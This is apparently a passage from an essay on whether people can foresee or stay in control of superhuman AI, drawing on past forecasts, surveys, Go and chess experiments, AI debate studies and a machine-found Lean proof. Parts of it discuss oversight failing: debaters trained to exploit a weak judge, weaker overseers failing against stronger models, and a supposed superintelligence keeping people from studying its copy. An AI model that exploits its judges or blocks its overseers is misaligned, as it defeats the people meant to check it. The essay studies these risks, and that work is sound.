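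Past transitions suggest that change will be slow mostly because of limits on production. Factories take years to build, experiments take time, and the slowest step limits total output. Handing decisions to an AI does not face all of these limits. A government could let an AI set its budget next month without constructing any new buildings, while growth stayed near 2% because the economy still depended on work done by people such as plumbers and nurses. Slow growth would therefore be poor evidence that people were still in charge. If the last tasks that machines can't do are physical, people could remain essential to the economy as workers for decades after they had stopped making its main decisions.

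## How well people have foreseen large technological change

Old forecasts can partly test Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what follows a transition. The industrial revolution is the best test case, because several able economists wrote down what they expected while it was happening. It involved no superhuman minds, so the economists' mistakes show how much a transition can surprise people when only humans are driving it.

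### What the economists expected

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines went into commercial use. Smith knew Watt, who had worked at the University of Glasgow while Smith taught there, yet steam hardly appears in the book. Smith attributed growth to saving and the division of labour. He expected a country to stop growing once it had all the capital that its land and trading position could employ.

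In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always press against the food supply. He assumed that Britain had 7 million people and that every 25 years their number would double if unchecked, while farmers could at best add food for another 7 million. After a century there would be 7 × 2⁴ = 112 million people and food for only 7 + 4 × 7 = 35 million. Britain's actual population in 1901, 37 million, was close to this food limit only by coincidence. The 1801 census had found over 10 million people rather than 7 million, and the British of 1901 ate better than their great-grandparents had. They imported most of their wheat, and couples had begun to have fewer children. Malthus's theory described earlier centuries fairly well but failed just as conditions changed.

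David Ricardo at first thought machinery benefited everyone. In 1821 he retracted this in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy*, writing that workers' fear of machines was "not founded on prejudice and error". In his example, an employer spends £13,000 a year on labour and makes a profit of £2,000. One year, half the workers build a machine instead of producing food and other necessities. The next year the profit is still £2,000, but only £5,500 is left to employ people, so many lose their jobs. Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery, and he thought extra saving could eventually create new work. The handloom weavers' wages fell much as his example suggests, but he did not foresee that British wages would rise faster than output after 1840.

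In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons calculated that if British coal consumption kept growing by 3.5% a year, it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion in 1961. He thought this impossible and concluded that Britain's growth would have to slow within a century. British coal output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913. Jevons considered petroleum as a substitute but rejected it because he thought its supply was far more limited than coal's. He was right that more efficient engines would increase the demand for coal by making steam power cheaper, and that Britain would lose its lead to countries with more coal, above all the United States.

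### Butler's letter

Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, made the forecast closest to the modern debate. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, he argued in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would become to people what people are to horses and dogs. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to look after them. "Day by day, however, the machines are gaining ground upon us," he wrote. He called for the destruction of every machine and said that if readers objected that this was impossible, their objection would prove that their servitude had already begun.

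Butler's tone was partly ironic, and he had no idea how a machine might think. But he set out a recognisable version of the handover argument, including the premise that people would find it hard to take back control. He gave no date, so his forecast can't be judged on timing.

### Errors of timing, size and kind

A forecaster can get the date of an event wrong, misjudge the size of an effect, or leave out something that changes the outcome. Smith's main error was to underestimate growth, which he thought would reach a limit that Britain passed long ago. Jevons also misjudged size, because he extended an exponential curve for a hundred years. Malthus's model left out the possibility that couples would grow richer and choose to have fewer children. Jevons made a similar error about oil, although he had considered it and misjudged it.

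Ricardo and Butler made their best predictions when they asked who would still need whom. In an 1821 letter, Ricardo considered machines that could do all the work people did. He wrote that "there would be no demand for labour" and that nobody without capital would be entitled to consume anything. Kulveit and colleagues made much the same point about AI two centuries later.

However, people still read Ricardo and Butler partly because they turned out to be interesting. Thousands of other pamphlets and letters made predictions about machines, and hardly anyone remembers the ones that failed. A fairer test would choose the forecasts before checking the results.

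### Scoring long-range forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged fewer than half of them to have arrived in time. The figure was about 80% for computing and communications. Albright attributed the higher rate to steady long-term trends in those fields, such as the falling cost of computer chips.

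In 2013, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared the accuracy of different forecasting methods. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, and quantitative methods were better than qualitative ones at predicting when something would happen. Experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late.

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts scored very differently depending on who judged them. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of the predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for the same year into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. The volunteers' ratings were "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the figure was about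 a quarter.

A hit rate also means little without probabilities. A forecaster who gives ten events a 90% chance each and sees nine happen has judged the odds as well as one who gives ten events a 10% chance each and sees one happen. Kahn and Wiener called their innovations "very likely", so their score of less than half is poor, though the same score would be very good for a list of unlikely events. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found that most old forecasts were too vague to score and lacked probabilities. He thought they supported few conclusions about how well people can forecast over decades.

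A worse problem with using these scores to test Vinge's claim is that they count only the events that somebody thought to list. A development that nobody imagined doesn't lower anyone's score, although that is exactly the kind of development people are supposed to be unable to foresee before a transition. The twentieth-century lists also cover a period of fairly steady growth in the leading economies, so they test foresight within an era better than foresight from one era to the next.

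### Scoring Vinge and other AI pioneers

Early AI researchers usually expected progress to come sooner than it did. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The archive collects only failed forecasts and ones that are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters were right.

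Vinge's own forecast has done better than these, but it is too early to judge it fully. His thirty-year estimate passed in 2023 without a general superintelligence, though his wider window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. He expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work before superintelligence arrived, which is happening, and to cause large-scale unemployment, which so far they have not.

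If a superintelligence arrived in 2029, Vinge would have predicted its arrival 36 years in advance, to within a 25-year window. That would be an impressive forecast of timing, but it would not support his view that people cannot foresee what comes afterwards. It would count slightly against a very strong version of that view, in which nobody can see a transition coming.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

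Recent forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, the opposite mistake to Simon and Minsky's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with events in October. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who took what company leaders expected within six months and allowed six to eighteen months would have done well.

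| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
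| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's and still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that progress on these tests tends to multiply scores. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress would raise a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

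These results are not fully independent. Faster progress in AI raises both benchmark scores and revenue, so anyone who misjudged the overall trend would miss on most rows at once. The results also cover a short period. Forecasters predicted the economy's slow response better than the speed of the technology. Most expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been little.

People who make bold public predictions tend to expect AI advances too soon, while panels that answer a fixed list of questions have recently tended to expect them too late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the "loudest" public predictions and had settled five by September. Only one had come true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early, including one that AI would be smarter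 than any human by the end of 2025. Todd's finding about company leaders is consistent with this.

### The AI Futures revisions

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, predicted better than most. Todd finds that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario, though it underestimated revenue. AI 2027 projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

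AI Futures has moved its forecast dates earlier several times this year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough at writing software that an AI company with it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The next update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

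The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development by a lot. Before November, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, so an error in that estimate would weaken much of their case.

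Someone who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If Kokotajlo had expected in January to hold an earlier date by December, he should have adopted the earlier date in January. Three revisions in the same direction are therefore weak evidence that the group was reacting too slowly, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

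### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers include more direct questions about human control. Since 2016, the AI Impacts project has run the largest series of these surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers to the latest one, from 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. However, people can favour that policy while disagreeing about what AI would do.

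The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the wording matters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each person received one of three versions at random:

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
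|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the median in the second row should not be higher than in the first. The difference is smaller than it looks because many people answer in round numbers. When the share who give at least 10% rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%.

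None of these versions isolates the domination claim, because they combine extinction with disempowerment and cover only permanent and severe cases. A world in which people lived well but machines made the decisions might not count. In a closer item, respondents rated how much concern people should have about AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing humans' role in making decisions. More than 30% thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern, but it ranked near the bottom of eleven scenarios. Misinformation ranked highest, at 86%.

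Sixty-one percent of the researchers surveyed gave less than a 40% chance that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices, and only 20% thought it likely. The median answer rose to an even chance for 2043, but the question for that year was whether users could do this with at least some leading systems, so the rise may reflect the easier question as much as the extra fifteen years.

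Wording affected dates even more. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. Opinion had also shifted in the other direction before. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey to take longer than researchers had expected in 2016.

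About 15% of the 20,000 people invited to the 2023 survey took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that the survey's framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The median risk estimate was also 5% among people who had thought little about the subject, so people already worried about AI did not produce that figure. A larger recent survey had a response rate of only 4%.

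Selection can greatly affect results in other surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly modified version of the disempowerment question, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, so they don't represent any wider group.

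Experts also disagree widely with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 panel that estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that settles one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

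### Does misjudging the speed mean misjudging the result?

People have repeatedly failed to foresee how fast AI would improve, but this doesn't show that they would also fail to foresee what a superintelligence would do. A forecaster could correctly predict when a superintelligence would arrive and have no idea what it would do next. Conversely, Ricardo foresaw what would follow if machines did all the work, without knowing when or whether they would.

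The errors in Todd's table would be about as likely whether or not people could foresee a superintelligence's actions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that those actions would be unforeseeable. They also think forecasts of AI progress had a 60% chance of failing as they did if the actions would be unforeseeable, and a 50% chance if they would be foreseeable. By Bayes' rule, the failed forecasts should raise their estimate from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. These numbers are only an illustration, but the shift stays small unless whatever made AI progress hard to forecast would also make a superintelligence's actions hard to foresee.

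Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new insights. He seems to have been wrong about how closely those abilities go together, as well as about how fast AI would improve. People who don't know what a system can do will overlook some of its options, so this kind of error bears more directly on predicting its actions than an error in forecasting revenue does.

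Researchers' forecasts become less certain at about the point Vinge would expect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, who broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI. Their predictions for what would happen after that diverged. But one of the main divisions, over explosive growth, was again largely about speed, with academics more sceptical than people at the leading companies.

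Underestimating the speed also leaves people less time to study each system before a stronger one replaces it. Todd improved his forecasts within a year because he could see from new results where he had gone wrong. Someone trying to predict a superintelligence would need the same kind of feedback, but might get it only after the system had begun making decisions people could not reverse. They might also not know the system's goals, whereas Ricardo knew what factory owners wanted.

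## Experiments with people and stronger machines

Nobody can yet test how people would fare with a general superintelligence, but machines have been beating people at particular tasks for almost thirty years. Researchers have used these machines to study whether people can predict a stronger system, improve on its decisions, learn from it or judge its arguments.

### Guessing the machine's move

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

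Most professionals expected Lee to beat AlphaGo because it had almost no public record against players of his strength, but he lost the match 4–1. They foresaw neither the result nor Move 37, so the move is an imperfect example of Vingean uncertainty, in which people foresee a smarter agent's victory but not its next step.

One startling move gives little idea of how often experts are surprised. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League measured how often professionals played the move recommended by KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. They matched it 28.5% of the time on average, and the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matched it 37.5% of the time, according to Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*. If each match were independent, even Shin would match ten moves in a row only about once in 18,000 attempts.

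These figures are an imperfect measure of how well players can predict KataGo. The players were choosing the move they thought best, not the one they expected from KataGo, and a position often has several moves of nearly equal value. But professionals often copy KataGo's recommendations from memory for the first 50 moves or so, so their match rate in the rest of the game is probably lower than the average.

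People who use language models need to predict whether an answer will be right, and they usually judge this from earlier answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports about 19,000 examples of how people make this inference, across 79 kinds of task. Participants learned whether a model had answered one question correctly and then estimated its chances on another. They generalised in consistent ways, much as they might about a person. One explained, "This question is just math, it should know."

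When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to trust them with. Success on one question had made people in the experiment too confident about others, because they assumed that a machine finds the same things easy and hard as a person does. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on the same questions than the now-obsolete ones tested, but better models do not correct that assumption.

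### Does the human still add anything?

In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to see whether a person using a program could play better than either alone. Kasparov tried this in 1998 in a match against Veselin Topalov, with each player free to consult a computer. They drew 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which some rival teams included grandmasters. Kasparov thought the amateurs won because they directed their machines better.

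Programs of that period still misjudged some kinds of position that people could recognise, so a person could correct them. Engines have since become much stronger. At the highest level, correspondence players, who are allowed to use engines and have days to think about each move, now draw nearly all their games. They would draw whether the humans added nothing or both added a little, so chess results now provide little evidence about Vinge's question.

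Other tasks leave more room to measure a contribution. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used AI that predates today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and has almost no overlap with the earlier analysis. AI agents found its papers and extracted the data. The table gives differences in performance in standard deviations, and a positive number means the human and AI did better together.

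| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 | – |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | – |

People did better with AI than without it in both analyses, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better still alone. The last two rows matter most for a superintelligence, which would be better than people at nearly everything. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the results worse.

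Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

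Knowing when to overrule an AI gets harder as the AI improves. In a yes-or-no task, overruling it helps only when it is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. If an AI is right 73% of the time, the odds that it is right are 73 to 27, so a warning sign justifies overruling it only if the sign is more than 2.7 times as common among its mistakes as among its correct answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the sign must be more than 99 times as common, so a reviewer who improved the first AI's decisions could make the second's worse.

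A person can remain useful by knowing something the machine doesn't, as a doctor may about a patient. Such knowledge is the kind of warning sign needed according to the arithmetic. People can also do a different part of the work. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the human and the AI handled separate sub-tasks, but this comparison is between different experiments, so it doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and notes that most experiments gave participants little help with learning, such as feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Teams did somewhat better where participants got this feedback, though the evidence is tentative.

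The 2026 result also depends on only 171 of the analysis's 1,955 comparisons, the ones that include the AI's performance on its own. The analysis is limited to peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems in it are well behind current ones. As a result, the average is probably too favorable to human involvement, at least for tasks where people only check the AI's decision.

### Following bad advice

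People often follow AI advice even when it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to assess, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. In the main part of the test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

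Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a smaller effect the same year among consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They designed one business problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4.

Both experiments are old by the standards of AI, and a newer model would probably solve the business problem. They are still useful evidence about domination through advice that people would lose too much by rejecting. Many of the radiologists and consultants followed bad advice even without that pressure.

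### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In principle, people could escape this dependence by learning what the machine has learned. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a chess program trained without human games. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that were stronger in the lines of play it selected than in those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if a second AI could learn it from examples and if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did.

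They then found chess positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. Each player first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, then studied its solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
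| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it with a pawn, and then brought it back. The detour was useful because the pawn's advance weakened the opposing king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen profitably in one possible line. The grandmaster understood the point after reading the calculations and called the move "clever".

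This is some evidence against Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. Human experts needed only a few examples, and no explanation in words, to learn at least part of what a superhuman system had discovered for itself.

The evidence is weak. No comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions, so the players may have improved only because the second set was easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. Grandmaster 4 improved by just one puzzle. A bigger limitation is that the researchers deliberately chose concepts that another learner could pick up, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. Even after the lessons, some of the best players in the world missed its move more than half the time. They often mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because old habits were stronger.

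### Has Go changed?

Go offers a much larger test, because professionals have trained with superhuman programs for nearly a decade. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 and concluded that human decisions improved after such programs appeared. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, disputes this in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* and thinks the same data show that AI made very little difference to how well people play. Memorised openings complicate the question, because players can improve their play by copying good moves they don't understand.

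In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied style instead of strength in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They represented each position as a network of groups of stones and disputed areas. A link between two of these is strong if a random extra stone tends to change the prospects of both. They measured tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which is high when one local fight can affect many others. Tension in professional games has risen, and players now leave more of the board unresolved, as engines do.

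The timing only partly supports the title's suggestion that AI caused the change. Tension began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were still far too weak to teach professionals anything. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level since, so AI probably strengthened a trend that something else had started. Higher tension also doesn't indicate greater skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. In close games, professionals still make more errors as the number of fights grows, while the engines' error rates stay low. People seem to have learned to enter the kind of position that strong programs choose, but not to play it as well as the programs do.

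### Winning with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He started each game with two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo also had to stop calculating while he thought. He attacked early in the first game and lost badly. In the other two he avoided fights and won by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Live in the Future quotes him as saying that beating AI on even terms is currently impossible.

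Shin could win without predicting KataGo's moves, as long as he kept the board simple enough that its superior calculation gained it fewer than 18 points. People would also begin any contest with a superintelligence from a strong position, since they own the land, run the armies and write the laws. In the second game, though, KataGo had won back about three quarters of the head start by the time the players counted the score. A lead that shrinks with every move is enough in a game of 200 or 300 moves, but it is much less reassuring in a contest with no set end.

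### The blind spot in Go programs

Some people can beat superhuman Go programs without a head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an AI purely to exploit the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The AI plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo strong enough to beat any human, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

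The attacking program wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. People can learn the trick too, and one of the researchers, a strong amateur player, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program.

KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. No single rating scale can rank all three, which is a problem for anyone who predicts outcomes from ratings. A spectator would be right to bet on KataGo against almost any opponent, but not against one that exploits its weakness. The result matters for the domination claim because it is the best evidence that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose to them.

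Repairing the weakness has proved surprisingly hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training. The original attacker then never won, but after further training, which took 8% as much computing power as the defence, it won 92% of the time with a slight variation.
- The researchers put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh attacker beat the result in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power, although it did worse when the program searched further ahead.
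- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it fell for the same trap.

Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, which a human teacher can explain to a novice in minutes. The programs learned to recognise particular rings but apparently did not learn the general pattern. In an August 2026 livestream, the former world number one Ke Jie said that people could still beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, as if they were stupid (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He added that the method works even after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

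It would be risky to count on finding such a weakness in a superintelligence. People played against superhuman Go programs for years, yet it took another AI to find the attack. That AI could also practise against an exact copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. A general superintelligence that lost this way could investigate why, and it might be able to keep people from experimenting on a copy.

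### What a board leaves out

Board games are convenient for experiments because everyone agrees on the rules. KataGo can only make legal moves, so a person who fails to predict its move still knows every move it could make. An agent acting in the real world may have options that nobody has listed, which is the problem Yudkowsky illustrated with the air conditioner. If anything, people would be worse at predicting such an agent than at predicting a game program.

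The players also know the machine's exact objective, whereas people might not know a superintelligence's. Shin could plan around the fact that KataGo maximises its score, and Lee could tell that move 37 was chosen to beat him.

The result of a Go game doesn't affect anything outside the game, either. A player who loses can set up the stones and try again, which is how people learned to use the ring attack. The match in Seoul also doesn't show whether people would hand decisions to a machine, because the rules required Shin to choose his own moves, and a company under pressure from competitors has no such rule.

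### Judging a debate between stronger systems

People who can't work out an answer themselves may still be able to judge an argument about it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge decides which system is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

A 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues gave this idea strong support. Human judges had to answer questions about a story that only the debaters had read. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, but they also had a tool that confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. In many real disputes, the judge has no such text to check quotations against. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier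 experiments without a hidden text had mixed results.

Their own experiments, which drew on 507 human judgments, did not use a hidden text. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, debated in three short turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. About half of the judges held a false belief about the topic beforehand. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

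Judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, a real improvement, but random guessing would have scored 50%. When judges questioned a single AI adviser instead, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The adviser argued for the false statement as often as the true one, so someone who believed everything it wrote would also have scored 50%. Groups of judges did better than individuals, and a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 46% to 65%. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related question that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy went from 51% to 58%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

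AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. This matters because people could never judge every dispute between fast AI systems and would have to leave most to weaker AI.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success fell in all four as the overseen model became stronger. When the stronger model was rated 400 Elo points higher, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debates. In the other three games, which involved spotting a liar, finding hidden flaws in code and supervising an adviser in a war game, it succeeded only 9% to 14% of the time.

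None of the human judges in these experiments faced a debater that had spent months learning to persuade them. Training can produce such debaters. In a 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues mention, models that practised debating in front of a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

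## What AI systems in use in 2026 show

Experiments with games and debates follow rules that researchers choose, but in 2026 people also use AI to prove theorems, write software and do paid freelance work. None of these systems is a general superintelligence, so studying them can't test either claim directly. If developers can't foresee what today's models will do, a much more capable system would probably surprise them more, but success at predicting today's models might not carry over to such a system. Similarly, a firm that keeps people in charge of work that AI does badly may not keep them in charge once AI does it well.

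Some of today's surprises may go away, though. A weak system can be hard to predict just because it makes strange mistakes, and better systems will make fewer of them.

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof also means that the 744-state machine, which would stop only if the hypothesis were false, will never stop.

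Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, instead of writing an ordinary paper. The proof runs to about 17 million lines. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need 16 years to finish it.

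Mathematicians and programmers who use Lean took a day to certify the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they checked:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained this statement, and experts had examined it carefully.
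2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker found no errors in 1,484,729 definitions and theorems.

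The hypothesis turned out to be true, as most mathematicians had long expected, but they did not expect AI to prove it so soon. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt in which an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but unexpectedly improved a known result about it. People can predict the result of a chess engine's games but not its moves. They could predict neither the result nor the steps of this attempt, because there is no record to go by when nobody has solved a problem before.

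### Why checking is easier than foreseeing

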